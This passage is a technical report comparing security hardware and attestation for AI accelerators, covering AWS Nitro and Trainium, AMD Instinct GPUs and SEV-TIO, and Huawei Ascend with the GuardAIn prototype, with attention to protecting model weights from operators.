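A flaw in the hypervisor could let one customer read another's memory, including a model being sent to an accelerator. In 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine to reduce this risk. Saidi describes it in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* as the only component that controls access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and where to run them, but it must send the engine a request to carry out any step that touches a customer's data, and the engine checks each request.

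The engine is small enough for AWS to prove properties of it mathematically. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the engineers wrote the engine in a restricted part of the programming language Rust and gave that part an exact mathematical meaning in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The model and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the engine in December 2025, according to AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and had grown to 330,000 by the engine's release.

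Each function in the engine has a contract that states what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. One part of the proof shows that every function behaves correctly, meaning that from any starting state its contract permits, it finishes and produces the promised result. The function therefore cannot crash or write outside its own memory.

Secrecy needs a different argument, which Amazon Science illustrates with two machines. Each has a public register that an observer can read and a private one that the observer cannot. The public registers match, so the observer cannot tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that reads the private register and, depending on its value, writes 1 to the public one. If the public registers now differ, the observer has learned something about the private ones. The proof shows that, for the steps it covers, an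 observer who could not distinguish two states before a step cannot distinguish them afterwards, except through disclosures the specification allows.

Chong, Dockins and colleagues list those steps, which include the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and some of the handling of memory faults and other interruptions. AWS has yet to verify some functions, including the management of PCI devices. An accelerator normally appears to the host as a PCI device, so the proof does not yet seem to cover the step that gives a chip to one customer and keeps it from the others. Saidi notes that the proof also assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly.

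The engine runs only on servers with Graviton5, AWS's latest in-house host processor, and appeared first on general-purpose machines. A comparison published by 3DTested lists Intel Xeon hosts for Trainium2 servers and the first Trainium3 servers, and Graviton hosts of an unspecified generation for the second Trainium3 design. If that is right, the proof doesn't cover Trainium2 servers, and it covers Trainium3 servers only where the host is a Graviton5.

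### How EC2 instance attestation works

Nitro's boot checks produce evidence for AWS. Customers got their own evidence in September 2025, when AWS released EC2 instance attestation. AWS (2025) acknowledged that customers could previously configure an instance to keep out their own administrators but could not verify that a given instance had that configuration. AWS says the feature works on instances "with AI chips and GPUs".

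Suppose a company wants to run a secret model on Trainium2 and release the key to the model's weights only to approved software. The guides AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* and AWS's *Attestable AMIs* give the procedure:

1. The company builds an attestable machine image, which is the file containing the operating system and applications from which an instance starts. The main file system should be read-only. A build tool computes a hash of its contents and places it in the command line, the list of settings that the operating system's kernel receives at start-up.
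2. Another tool calculates the values that the measurement registers should hold after a correct boot. These are the reference hashes.
3. The company puts the reference hashes into the access policy of a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). That key can decrypt the model's weights.
4. The instance boots from the image, and NitroTPM records measurements of the software in its registers.
5. The instance requests an attestation document and supplies a public key to include in it. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document, which also contains the register values.
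6. The instance sends the document to KMS with a request to decrypt. If the registers match the policy, KMS performs the decryption and encrypts the result with the supplied public key, so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The company can compare the document with the reference hashes itself, or have a business partner do so, instead of using KMS as the verifier. If the company uses KMS, AWS makes the root of trust, operates the machine and checks the evidence, as Google does for its own fleet.

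AWS's *Amazon EC2 Now Supports NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot* describes NitroTPM as a virtual TPM, which behaves like the standard chip but belongs to the virtual machine, so there is no separate chip for the customer to identify. The attestation document therefore comes from AWS's hypervisor, not from a Trainium chip, and it describes only the virtual machine.

### Which changes the registers reveal

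Three of the registers matter most. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that register 4 covers the programs that run during the first stage of booting the image. In an attestable image, these programs carry hashes of whatever they load next, so one measurement can cover the entire software image. Register 12 covers the command line passed to the boot program. It has to be checked along with register 4, because someone could otherwise change the boot program's settings without changing the program itself.

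A company that signs its own images can instead base the key policy on register 7, which holds a hash of the instance's secure boot policy, including the certificate that a boot program's signature must match. The company can then update its software without changing the key policy. But an old image with a known flaw also passes, because it carries a valid signature from the same company. To block old images, the company has to issue a new certificate, put it into new images and change the key policy.

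Registers 0 and 1 normally record the earliest boot code and its data. AWS controls this code, and it keeps both registers constant in NitroTPM so that it can update the code safely. If the registers changed with each update, any customer whose policy included them would lose access to its keys until it had obtained and approved the new values.

The drawback is that a customer cannot detect a change, let alone tell a security fix from a malicious one. Ordinary measured boot would expose the change. AWS could have let the registers vary and published a reference value for every release, as makers of other attestation systems do. Customers would have had more to manage, but they could have checked AWS's code as well as their own.

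The table applies this to a policy that requires the expected values of registers 4 and 12.

| What someone changes | Effect on the registers | Does KMS still release the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or boot program in the customer's image | Register 4 changes | No |
| Application files, with the image rebuilt to match | Register 4 changes | No |
| Command line passed to the boot program | Register 12 changes | No |
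| AWS's earliest boot code | Registers 0 and 1 stay constant | Yes |
| Firmware on the Trainium chip | No effect documented | Yes, if no register covers it |

As with other measured boot systems, the registers do not show a break-in that happens after start-up. If the file system is read-only, a restart removes the attacker's changes.

### Which Trainium machines have NitroTPM

AWS names its Trainium machines Trn1, Trn2 and Trn3, after the generations of the chip. In July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed Trn2 and its variant Trn2u, but not Trn1 or Trn3. An April 2026 copy on AWS's main site has the same Trainium entries.

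Trn3 and Trn1 may be missing from the NitroTPM list for different reasons. Trn3 is also missing from AWS's general list of accelerated machines from July 2026, so AWS may simply not have updated its documentation yet. Trn1 does appear in the general list, which makes its exclusion from the NitroTPM list look deliberate. NitroTPM works on Inf1, which uses AWS's still older Inferentia chips, so Trn1's age does not explain the exclusion.

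AWS also doesn't offer NitroTPM on Outposts, which are racks of AWS hardware on a customer's own premises. Nor does it offer it in Local Zones or Wavelength Zones, which are smaller AWS sites outside its main data-centre regions. Customers therefore lack this form of attestation where people other than AWS's usual staff are most likely to have access to the machines.

### Why evidence about the host is not evidence about the accelerator

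The attested image contains the driver that the host uses to send work to Trainium, so a customer can prove that it is using the right driver. But Trainium runs its own firmware on its own processors, and the host's registers record that firmware only if a trusted component measures it and reports the result.

If an attacker replaced the firmware on one Trainium chip with a version that keeps a copy of every model it receives, every check in the attestation procedure would still pass. The host would boot the approved image, and registers 4 and 12 would have the expected values. KMS would release the key, the host would decrypt the weights, and the genuine driver would load them onto the altered chip, giving the attacker the model.

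The driver could read the firmware version from the chip, but without a DICE-style identity key in the chip, altered firmware can report a false version. Alternatively, the Nitro Controller could measure the firmware before the chip runs it and have the result included in the attestation document. NitroTPM's registers 2 and 3, for "extended or pluggable" code and its data, would not normally hold this measurement, because by convention they record code that an add-in device supplies for the host processor to run, not the firmware that runs on the device. AWS does not connect them with Trainium.

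The Controller may well stop this attack by preventing a server with altered Trainium firmware from starting. The customer would then be safe, but would have cryptographic proof only for the host and would have to take AWS's word for the accelerator.

On its confidential computing page, AWS says that instance memory is always encrypted on host processors from Graviton2, AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake onwards, but it makes no such statement about the memory attached to Trainium. Its guides to Nitro and attestation also don't mention a device identity key in the Trainium chip. These gaps in AWS's security documentation don't prove that the hardware lacks either feature, and there may be more detail in Annapurna's patents or in the manuals for Neuron, the software customers use to program Trainium.

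### What became of the 2024 plan for Trainium2

In April 2024, AWS promised something that sounded closer to chip-level protection. *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS* (AWS, 2024) described an "end-to-end encrypted flow" in which customers would keep their data encrypted, prove to KMS that the right application was running, then decrypt the data and load it into an accelerator, out of reach of their own administrators. AWS planned to offer this on Trainium2 and on machines with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and said both chips "offer secure communications between devices".

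EC2 instance attestation, released in 2025, does much of what AWS had planned. It allows a key to be released only to approved software, it can prove that a customer's administrators are locked out, and it runs on Trn2. AWS did not present it as fulfilling the earlier promise, but the steps are nearly the same.

The part about communications between devices is harder to trace. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* says that all traffic over EFA, AWS's network between servers, is encrypted in transit. The Nitro Cards provide this encryption, so it too is a server-level feature. Trainium chips also exchange data over direct links called NeuronLink, which the statement about EFA does not cover. The security guides also do not specify whether the host encrypts data sent to the chip. The 2024 wording, in which the customer decrypts the data and then loads them, suggests that Trainium2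 receives them unencrypted. AWS may have meant that the chip can encrypt its links, but it has not published enough for a customer to check.

### AWS's argument that operators are already excluded

AWS does not regard the missing chip-level features as a gap in its protection. It argues that a system can keep data confidential from its operator either by encrypting the data or by giving the operator no means of access. AWS says there is "no mechanism" for its employees to enter a Nitro instance or to reach data that a customer sends to an accelerator, and it explicitly includes Trainium. The protection is always on and requires no change to the customer's software.

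*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists the measures behind the claim. The Nitro Cards separate management from the customer's work, the host has no shell or remote login, and AWS authenticates and logs every use of its administrative interfaces. AWS is also bound by contract to the restrictions on operators, which are in its Service Terms. Wilson, an AWS vice president, adds that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". That is fair, because a customer who uses a confidential Nvidia GPU has to trust Nvidia. But Nvidia does not usually run the data center, whereas AWS designs Trainium, writes the Nitro firmware and operates the servers.

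An outside review supports part of the argument. AWS hired NCC Group, the consultancy that later reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, to examine the Nitro design in the last quarter of 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes an architecture review focused on specific claims about the security of Nitro's programming interfaces. NCC Group "found no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise those claims, one of which is that no employee of the cloud provider can log in to the underlying host.

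The review is good evidence that the design described to NCC Group has no administrative back door, but it is weaker evidence about Trainium. NCC Group's finding was about the design, so it doesn't establish whether the firmware on a particular server follows that design. NCC Group also describes Nitro as cards, a security chip and a hypervisor, and this description doesn't cover accelerators. The review came before AWS offered Trainium2, instance attestation or the Isolation Engine. Wilson's statement that it affirmed "all Nitro System security claims" is therefore broader than the work Redford describes.

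AWS can replace the firmware on Nitro Cards and the whole hypervisor while customers' instances keep running, and customers barely notice. This lets AWS close security holes quickly, but AWS could also use it to add a way in, which the current software lacks. No NitroTPM register is documented as recording the hypervisor. The contract gives a customer a legal claim if AWS breaks its promise, but a regulator who wants to know what AWS itself is doing is not a party to that contract.

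AWS plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs, according to Saidi. Inspection would be more useful if AWS also published a hash of each release and gave customers a signed measurement of the version in use, because inspectors could then match the code they reviewed to the code running on the server.

### When Trainium leaves AWS's data centres

So far AWS has been able to rely on the servers around Trainium for protection because it has also owned those servers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has confirmed that the company will sell Trainium to outside customers. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that sales will start with Trainium3 in 2027, and TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) says they will start late that year.

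Trainium's protection outside Amazon's own data centres depends largely on what Amazon ships. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon plans an integrated package, not separate accelerators, and is already trying the chips in data centres it does not operate. A package with a Nitro Controller and Security Chip could keep the boot checks. Outposts are a partial precedent. AWS adds a Nitro Security Key to them to protect the encrypted drive that holds the server's firmware, but they lack NitroTPM and therefore instance attestation.

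A buyer could also remove the Trainium boards and install them in another server. AWS has documented no way for a chip separated from Nitro to prove its identity or reject altered firmware. Trainium4, which AWS expects to put into production in the second half of 2027, might change this, but *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) gives only performance and efficiency figures for it.

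## What do AMD's Instinct accelerators offer, and what changed with the MI400 series?

AMD sells its Instinct GPUs to many owners, which makes it the closest comparison with Nvidia. Constellation Research's *AMD eyes AI inference gains with new Instinct accelerators* lists AWS, DigitalOcean, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as cloud users of the chips, and Dell, HPE and Supermicro as server makers. AMD describes its newest system, the Helios rack, as a blueprint from which partners build racks under their own brands, and doesn't sell it as a finished product. Governments are customers too. The MI430X, due in 2027, will go into the US Department of Energy's Discovery supercomputer and two European ones, Alice Recoque and Herder.

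Once AMD has shipped a GPU, other people run the server and control the building. Google can refuse work to a TPU that fails attestation, but AMD describes no central service that can do the same to a GPU in somebody else's data centre, so the protection has to ship with the GPU. An advantage of this separation is that a customer who rents the GPU can ask AMD, which does not operate the machine, to vouch for it.

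The MI400 series brings the largest change so far. Its first member, the MI455X, has a root of trust in the GPU itself and supports a trusted execution environment. AMD gives the chip's launch date as 23 July 2026. AMD has said that these features exist, but has published far less about how a customer would use them.

### From the board to the chip, again

The best evidence on the MI300 series is in the firmware release notes. In its May 2026 notes for the MI300X, AMD (2026) describes an update bundle that includes firmware for the GPU, the management controller, the voltage regulators and several other parts, including one labelled ROT, for root of trust. The root of trust therefore runs some firmware that AMD can replace, in addition to any code fixed at the factory. AMD doesn't explain in the notes what the root of trust checks or whether it can sign an attestation.

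AMD made more specific promises for the MI350 series. A May 2025 datasheet lists secure boot, "Secure Update & Recovery" and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". Secure boot stops an attacker who controls the host from loading GPU firmware that copies customers' models. Recovery normally lets a chip with damaged firmware load a good copy, so a failed update does not ruin the chip. The DICE identity is meant to expose a counterfeit GPU.

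A bug report shows that at least part of this exists in working machines. In November 2025, AMD (2025) noted that "EROT certificates" on the MI355X appeared as "NOT VALID" when queried through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. The certificates were sound, but the machine's clock was set to a date before they took effect. This is stronger evidence than the datasheet because someone had retrieved the certificates from a real system.

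EROT usually means an external root of trust, a security chip outside the processor it protects. The abbreviation and the phrase "platform-level" together suggest that the identity belongs to a circuit board. MI350 GPUs are modules that plug into a baseboard, eight at a time. If the security chip is on the baseboard, a module loses its identity when someone moves it to another server. AMD does not specify which board carries the chip, and the GPU may also have its own key.

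AMD describes the MI455X differently. In its white paper on the CDNA 5 architecture, AMD says the GPU has a "silicon root of trust" and adds support for SPDM, the protocol for requesting certificates and measurements. AMD (2026) also describes the DICE identity as "device-level" in a July brief on Helios. If the wording is accurate, the identity is a chip-level feature that the GPU keeps when it is resold.

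### The generations compared

The table lists what AMD documents for each generation. The MI300X column is based mainly on firmware notes, so a gap there is weak evidence that the chip lacks the feature.

| Feature | MI300X | MI350 series | MI455X and Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Has its own firmware | Has its own firmware; probably external | In the GPU |
| Secure boot | Not mentioned | Listed | Listed |
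| Identity and attestation | Not mentioned | DICE, platform-level | DICE, device-level, with SPDM |
| Isolation between tenants | Partitions within a GPU | Up to eight partitions | Up to eight partitions, plus isolated groups of GPUs |
| Protection of links between GPUs | Not mentioned | "Link security", method not given | Optional AES-256-GCM encryption |
| Memory encryption | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Listed, but which memory is unclear |
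| TEE with trusted I/O | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Listed |

AMD's Instinct GPUs can isolate tenants from one another through a standard called SR-IOV, which makes one GPU appear to the host as several virtual devices, each assigned to a different virtual machine. AMD says an MI350 GPU can split into eight parts, each with 36 gigabytes of memory. Cloud companies can use this today on the configurations and operating systems listed in AMD's release notes. But the host's driver still controls the physical device, so partitions alone don't prevent the operator from accessing tenants' data.

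Helios applies the same idea to a whole rack. Its 72 GPUs sit in trays of four, and an operator can combine trays, adjacent or not, into separate "Virtual Pods". AMD says that a program called Fabric Manager sets up these pods and that a fault in one does not stop the others. The operator runs Fabric Manager, so a customer who distrusts the operator needs stronger protection than a pod boundary.

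Encrypting the links meets that need. Data sent between MI455X GPUs leaves each tray over copper cables and passes through switches, so someone could tap a cable or tamper with a switch. A circuit in the GPU's link interface can encrypt this traffic with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that also detects alterations. This is more than Google or AWS documents for the direct links between its chips, and it resembles what Nvidia offers on Blackwell. AMD calls the encryption optional, so a customer needs attestation to show that it is on. AMD also hasn't explained how the GPUs agree on keys or whether the switches ever handle unencrypted data.

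The brief's promise of memory encryption could refer to the GPUs' 31 terabytes, to the memory of the 18 EPYC server processors in Helios, or to both. EPYC processors have long encrypted their memory. The CDNA 5 white paper covers the GPU's memory at length but describes encryption only for the links. The GPU's memory is inside the chip's package, as in Google's Ironwood.

The brief also lists "runtime attestation", which could mean at least two things. A running GPU may return the measurements it took at start-up whenever it receives a new request, which would not reveal a later break-in. Or it may measure its firmware again while running, which could reveal some later break-ins. AMD does not specify which it means.

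### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's SEV, divides a confidential virtual machine's memory into an encrypted private part, which host software cannot write to, and a shared part, which the host can access. A table records the owner of every memory page, and the hardware checks it on each access. On its own, SEV-SNP treats every request from a device as if it came from the host, so a GPU can reach only the shared part.

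Data in the shared part stays secret only if the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt it themselves, as they can with Nvidia's H100. AMD's datasheet and architecture paper for the MI350 describe no such encryption. Based on the documented features, a confidential virtual machine with one of these GPUs attached would therefore not keep data secret once it is sent to the GPU.

SEV Trusted I/O, or SEV-TIO, is AMD's host-side implementation of TDISP, which gives a device direct access to the private part. In a white paper, AMD (2023) sets out the procedure. With a GPU as the device, it would run as follows:

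1. The host's software finds that the GPU supports TDISP and notifies the AMD Secure Processor, a security controller inside the EPYC chip. The Secure Processor opens an SPDM session with a security manager in the GPU. The host carries the messages between them, but the session's encryption stops it from reading or altering them.
2. The two controllers agree on keys for the PCIe bus. Encryption runs all the way from the processor's port to the GPU, so a switch or probe in between sees only encrypted data.
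3. The host assigns the GPU, or one of its virtual devices, to the virtual machine. The Secure Processor then has the GPU lock its configuration.
4. The virtual machine fetches the GPU's certificate chain, its measurements and a report on how the host has mapped the GPU's control registers. The report matters because a malicious host could connect some of those addresses to a different device.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, it authorises access to its private memory. The Secure Processor records this permission in a table that the host cannot write to.
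6. The GPU enters its "run" state and exchanges data directly with private memory. Its security settings remain locked.
7. When the customer has finished, the GPU must erase the customer's data before it unlocks for someone else.

The configuration is locked before the virtual machine checks it because otherwise the host could present a safe configuration, wait for approval and then change it. If anyone tries to change a locked setting, the GPU either rejects the change or enters an error state. The host can still take the GPU back at any time, so the procedure protects the customer's data but doesn't guarantee that the customer can keep using the GPU.

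The processor and the GPU must both support the procedure. AMD says its processors gained trusted I/O with the EPYC 9005 series. It also documents trusted I/O for the MI455X GPU, which it designed to work with the newer EPYC 9006. An MI350 GPU in an EPYC 9005 server therefore has a suitable host but no documented TDISP support of its own. AMD could perhaps add the security manager through firmware, but encrypting the bus at full speed normally requires a circuit in the GPU's PCIe interface.

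The published procedure does not fully apply even to the MI455X, because TDISP is a PCIe standard and the MI455X connects to its host through Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link. Infinity Fabric also lets the host processor read the GPU's memory directly and keep copies in its own cache, so the hardware must restrict the host's access to the GPU's memory as strictly as the GPU's access to the host's. AMD may use the same sequence of locking, checking and running over the new link, but it has not published the details. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) predates the MI455X by a year and is labeled "Technical Preview".

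### What a customer can use now

Attestation already works on AMD's EPYC processors. AMD publishes root certificates for each EPYC generation up to the 9005 series, runs an online service that supplies the certificate for an individual chip, and offers SEV firmware for download. AMD's *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV* is a public guide to an open-source tool for requesting and checking attestation reports. A customer can therefore verify a rented EPYC machine without having to trust the cloud company's claims about it. Google's Private AI Compute already depends on AMD's processors for its enclaves.

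A customer of the MI455X would need four things to do the same for the GPU:

- a certificate chain that leads back to AMD
- software that requests the GPU's measurements
- reference values for every approved firmware release
- a cloud service that attaches the GPU to a confidential virtual machine

AMD's white paper, Helios brief and software overview point to none of these. The overview describes programs for managing the rack's network, power and health in some detail, but no attestation tool. So far, the only public information about the GPU's attestation is a line in a brochure. AMD may supply more to large customers in private, since even the SEV-TIO specification on its public website is marked for distribution under a non-disclosure agreement.

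The MI455X is also very new. In early August 2026, xpu.pub (2026) reported that it would ship later that quarter, and AMD expected large deployments of Helios in the second half of the year. Nvidia, by comparison, already supplies reference values for its GPUs.

AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes how to obtain measurements from the MA35D, a smaller accelerator card for video, and how to generate a signed file of reference values in a standard format. AMD could provide the same for the MI455X without changing the chip, if the chip's root of trust works as AMD describes, but it would have to publish the reference values and keep them up to date.

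Processor support for trusted I/O is also not fully settled, even where it is listed as a feature. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* calls the underlying PCIe mechanisms "emerging" and says their use on the EPYC 9005 depends on the platform and the device. Operating systems need changes too, and Kardashevskiy was still coordinating these with other Linux developers in *SEV TIO* (2024).

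AMD lists "Integrated Caliptra" among the new features of the EPYC 9006, the host processor in every Helios tray, but does not name the design behind the MI455X GPU's own root of trust. Caliptra is an open root-of-trust design that AMD helped start. The GPU could use it too, since CHIPS Alliance intends it for GPUs as well as processors, but AMD's membership doesn't prove that it does. Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, whereas outsiders would have to trust AMD or its auditors about a private design.

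### What the firmware record shows about updating chips

AMD can change the firmware on GPUs it sold years ago. Its revision history for the MI300X lists 14 releases between July 2024 and May 2026. Each release updates several components, so a verifier would need reference values for the board's other processors as well as the GPU. The verifier would also have to decide how long to accept each old release, because owners do not all update at the same time.

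The MI350X blocks at least some firmware downgrades, though AMD does not explain how the system decides which ones. AMD's October 2025 release notes list a fix for a fault in which the system blocked a downgrade without warning the administrator (AMD, 2025). The same release fixed a timing problem in the root of trust that had caused false errors in its self-test.

The notes also include a field for the identity of the key that signs one configuration component. Its value was 0 in November 2025, but AMD (2026) lists 20 in the notes for May 2026. AMD does not explain the change. If the field means what its name suggests, AMD can move deployed boards to a different signing key, which would be useful if the old one were stolen.

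In May 2026, AMD disclosed that the remote-management firmware on some Instinct GPUs could let a privileged attacker read a small amount of memory outside the permitted range. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026) lists the MI300A, MI300X, MI308X and MI325X as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident centre, marks the MI300X and MI300A "No fix planned". AMD has also published a bulletin on three flaws in the Redfish interface of the MI300X's management controller.

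Leaving the first flaw unfixed is reasonable for ordinary customers, because an attacker who already has administrator rights gains little from it. In governance, however, a regulator's most likely opponent is the chip's owner, who has those rights from the start. Severity scores that are lower because an attack requires administrator access therefore understate the risk when the regulator is inspecting the administrator.

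Fixes for the host can involve more steps. When AMD found flaws in EPYC processors that affected SEV-SNP, it put the fixes into a firmware package for server makers. MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* shows one of those makers releasing BIOS versions with the fixes for its own models. The owner then had to install them. A rule that depended on new firmware could stall at any of these stages. An owner who did not want the new function could also keep the old release, and blocking downgrades on a GPU would not prevent that.

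## What security hardware do Huawei's Ascend chips have?

Like AMD, Huawei makes both an accelerator, Ascend, and a server processor that can host it, Kunpeng. It also makes the management chip on the server's board and runs a cloud business. Huawei documents a root of trust and confidential virtual machines for Kunpeng. These virtual machines can now use one model of Ascend chip, but the host provides the protection. Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory built a prototype called GuardAIn that instead changes an Ascend chip's firmware so that customers have to trust only the accelerator.

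### Signed firmware on Ascend

Ascend firmware includes the chip's operating system and power management, according to Huawei's *Software Package Preparation*. Anyone who can replace the firmware controls the chip. Huawei supplies a tool called ascend-cert that checks the signature on an installation package. The tool needs the package, the signature file and a list of revoked certificates, according to Huawei's *Signature Verification*.

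The tool protects an honest administrator from a tampered download. But an administrator who wants to install altered firmware can skip the tool's check, and only a check inside the chip could stop them.

Huawei researchers Dhar, Thorens and colleagues write in *GUARDAIN*, a paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, that a control processor inside the Ascend 910A starts a minimal Linux system through measured boot. In their design, this processor also checks the firmware's version and Huawei's signature on it. The design's root of trust is a hardware security module on the chip, a protected block that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations. Its root key, which nobody can extract, is in fuses that Huawei programs at the factory. This design would make secure boot and device identity chip-level features.

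The researchers had help from people who know Ascend's firmware, which makes their account of the chip more credible. But they state measured boot as a fact about the 910A and list the security module among their trust assumptions, so the evidence for the module is somewhat weaker. Wang and colleagues credit Huawei with complete attestation, but their survey covers research designs as well as products, so it does not show whether Ascend cards are sold with it.

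### The root of trust in the Kunpeng host

Huawei's *Hardware RoT* describes a product, the Kunpeng processor. Both the processor and the management chip have a root public key and a root key in their fuses. These keys support secure boot and DICE, the scheme that ties a device's keys to its firmware. The processor also has a security module with defences against physical attacks, including fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip to make it skip a check.

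Kunpeng's secure boot accepts only officially released software, according to Huawei's *Secure Boot*, so a server's owner cannot substitute their own firmware. Kunpeng also supports measured boot, which Huawei calls trusted boot. According to Huawei's *Trusted Boot*, the root of trust verifies and measures the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware), the BIOS then measures the boot loader, and a TPM stores the results. Each stage starts immediately after it is measured, which leaves an attacker little time to replace its code.

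Huawei says that the core boot firmware, the security module and the management system have passed Common Criteria evaluations at levels EAL4+ or EAL5+. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories test products against stated security claims, at one of seven levels of rigour. These evaluations are better evidence than marketing claims, but when an Ascend card is in a Kunpeng server, all these features belong to the server rather than the card.

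### Can a confidential virtual machine use an Ascend chip?

Kunpeng's confidential virtual machines build on TrustZone, Arm's technology for separating a processor into a normal part and a secure part. TrustZone originally protected small programs that a device's maker had approved, while Huawei's version, virtCCA, protects whole virtual machines. Huawei's *Introduction* to the feature on the Kunpeng 920 lists remote attestation, memory encryption based on a hardware key, and "confidential device passthrough", which gives a virtual machine direct use of a PCIe device.

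Version 25.3.0 of Huawei's BoostKit software lets a confidential virtual machine use a single Ascend 310P, a chip for running finished models, according to Huawei's *Change Description*. That version probably dates from December 2025. An earlier list of compatible devices, in Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough*, includes network cards, drives and two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and L20, but no Ascend chip. The next BoostKit version, 26.0.RC1, lets confidential containers (packaged applications with similar protection) run models on a single Ascend card, according to Huawei's *Feature Updates*, which doesn't name the chip. Neither release extends the feature to a model spread over several Ascend chips. A virtual machine with a passed-through device also cannot move to another server while running.

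The accelerator needs no changes because the protection is in the Kunpeng processor. Huawei's *Device Passthrough (Physical Functions)* describes a protection controller in the part of the processor that manages the PCIe bus. The controller filters traffic in both directions, so the confidential virtual machine can reach the device but the host's ordinary software cannot. The method therefore also works with other companies' hardware, such as the MX C500 accelerator in Huawei's *Overview* of another setup.

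The drawback is that device passthrough "does not support device authentication", according to Huawei's *Enabling Device Passthrough*. Under TDISP, the virtual machine checks a device's certificate and measurements before letting it access private memory. With virtCCA, a dishonest operator could install an imitation 310P that copies every model it receives. The customer's attestation would still pass, because it covers only the virtual machine and the host. Wang and colleagues identify this weakness in Host-type designs.

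Huawei also advertises passthrough as faster than methods that encrypt and decrypt the data, so the data probably cross the bus unencrypted, where someone with a probe could read them. The controller blocks the host's software, but a person in the server room may have other ways to reach the data.

### GuardAIn's design, which trusts only the accelerator

GuardAIn began in 2024 as Ascend-CC. It is designed for three parties who distrust one another: a model owner who wants to keep its weights secret, a data owner who wants to keep its questions and answers secret, and a cloud company that runs the server. The design assumes that the cloud company controls everything, including the host's operating system and drivers, except the accelerator. It does not try to stop the cloud company from refusing service or to defend against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

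The Ascend 910A has 32 AI cores for heavy arithmetic. Four general-purpose Arm cores, called AI CPUs, handle other work and have instructions that speed up encryption. A control processor runs the firmware, and a task scheduler assigns work to the cores. A memory management unit controls which parts of the accelerator's memory the host can reach over PCIe.

Before sending anything secret, the model owner and the data owner each agree on a key with the chip through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends a public value and combines the one it receives with its own secret to compute the shared key. The host carries these messages but cannot compute the key. The chip derives its temporary keys for the exchange from its root key and the firmware measurement, much as in DICE, and sends its signed firmware version, so an owner can refuse a chip that runs old or altered firmware. The model owner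 and the chip share one key, K_M, and the data owner and the chip share another, K_D. Neither owner learns the other's key.

The owners need a way to know which public keys belong to genuine chips, and Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud company has a public key infrastructure for this. That assumption is awkward because if the cloud company also decided which keys were genuine, it could vouch for a key of its own and read everything the owners sent. A certificate that Huawei issued at the factory would avoid this problem.

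The host then loads the encrypted model and data and tells the chip to run the model. The order of the next steps is essential, because the chip can only compute on decrypted data and the host could otherwise read them:

1. The task scheduler has the control processor remove the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the working space. If this fails, the run stops.
2. The chip checks that the host has not altered the model's programs or their order.
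3. The AI CPUs decrypt the model and data in place, and the chip runs the model.
4. The AI CPUs encrypt the answer with the data owner's key.
5. The chip overwrites the input with zeros and gives the host access to the encrypted answer.

The model stays decrypted and locked between questions, so the chip has to prepare it only once. The host chooses where the output goes, and a malicious host could choose a location that overlaps the model, so that the chip would later unlock both. The firmware prevents this by refusing any output location that is already in use.

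The host can still see which layers the model has and in what order, because the host's software needs this information to schedule the work. The model owner can disguise the layers' names.

### How GuardAIn attests each task

The host sends the accelerator a list of tasks, each with the memory address of a small program. Encrypting the programs does not stop the host from rearranging the list or adding a task that copies the weights into the output. GuardAIn uses task attestation to detect these changes.

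The method relies on message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the right tag. Suppose that a model has three programs, B1 to copy data in, B2 to multiply two matrices and B3 to copy the result out. The model owner computes a tag for each program and then one for the whole sequence:

T1 = MAC(K_M, B1), and likewise T2 and T3

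S = MAC(K_M, T1 || T2 || T3)

The data owner receives S. The host places the programs in the chip's memory, say at addresses 10, 20 and 30, and reports these addresses to the data owner, who computes two more tags:

P1 = MAC(K_D, addresses)

P2 = MAC(K_D, S)

After locking the memory, the task scheduler reads the addresses from the actual task list and recomputes P1. The AI CPUs then decrypt the program at each address, check its tag, and recompute S and P2. They decrypt the weights only if everything matches.

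If the host reports 10, 20, 30 but queues the tasks as 10, 30, 20, the chip computes a different P1 and stops. If the host also reported the false order to the data owner, P1 would match, but the programs would be in the order B1, B3, B2, so P2 would be wrong. If the host put a different program at one of the addresses, that program would fail its own tag check.

The protocol authenticates the programs and their addresses, but each task also contains the addresses of the data its program works on, which the protocol, as published, does not check. A host colluding with the data owner might therefore be able to point a genuine copying program at the weights. Dhar and colleagues offer an informal security analysis, not a proof, so this part of the protocol deserves a closer look before anyone relies on it.

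Task attestation makes the chip reject an altered workload, but it does not by itself give an outsider a record of what the chip has computed.

### What ran on a real chip

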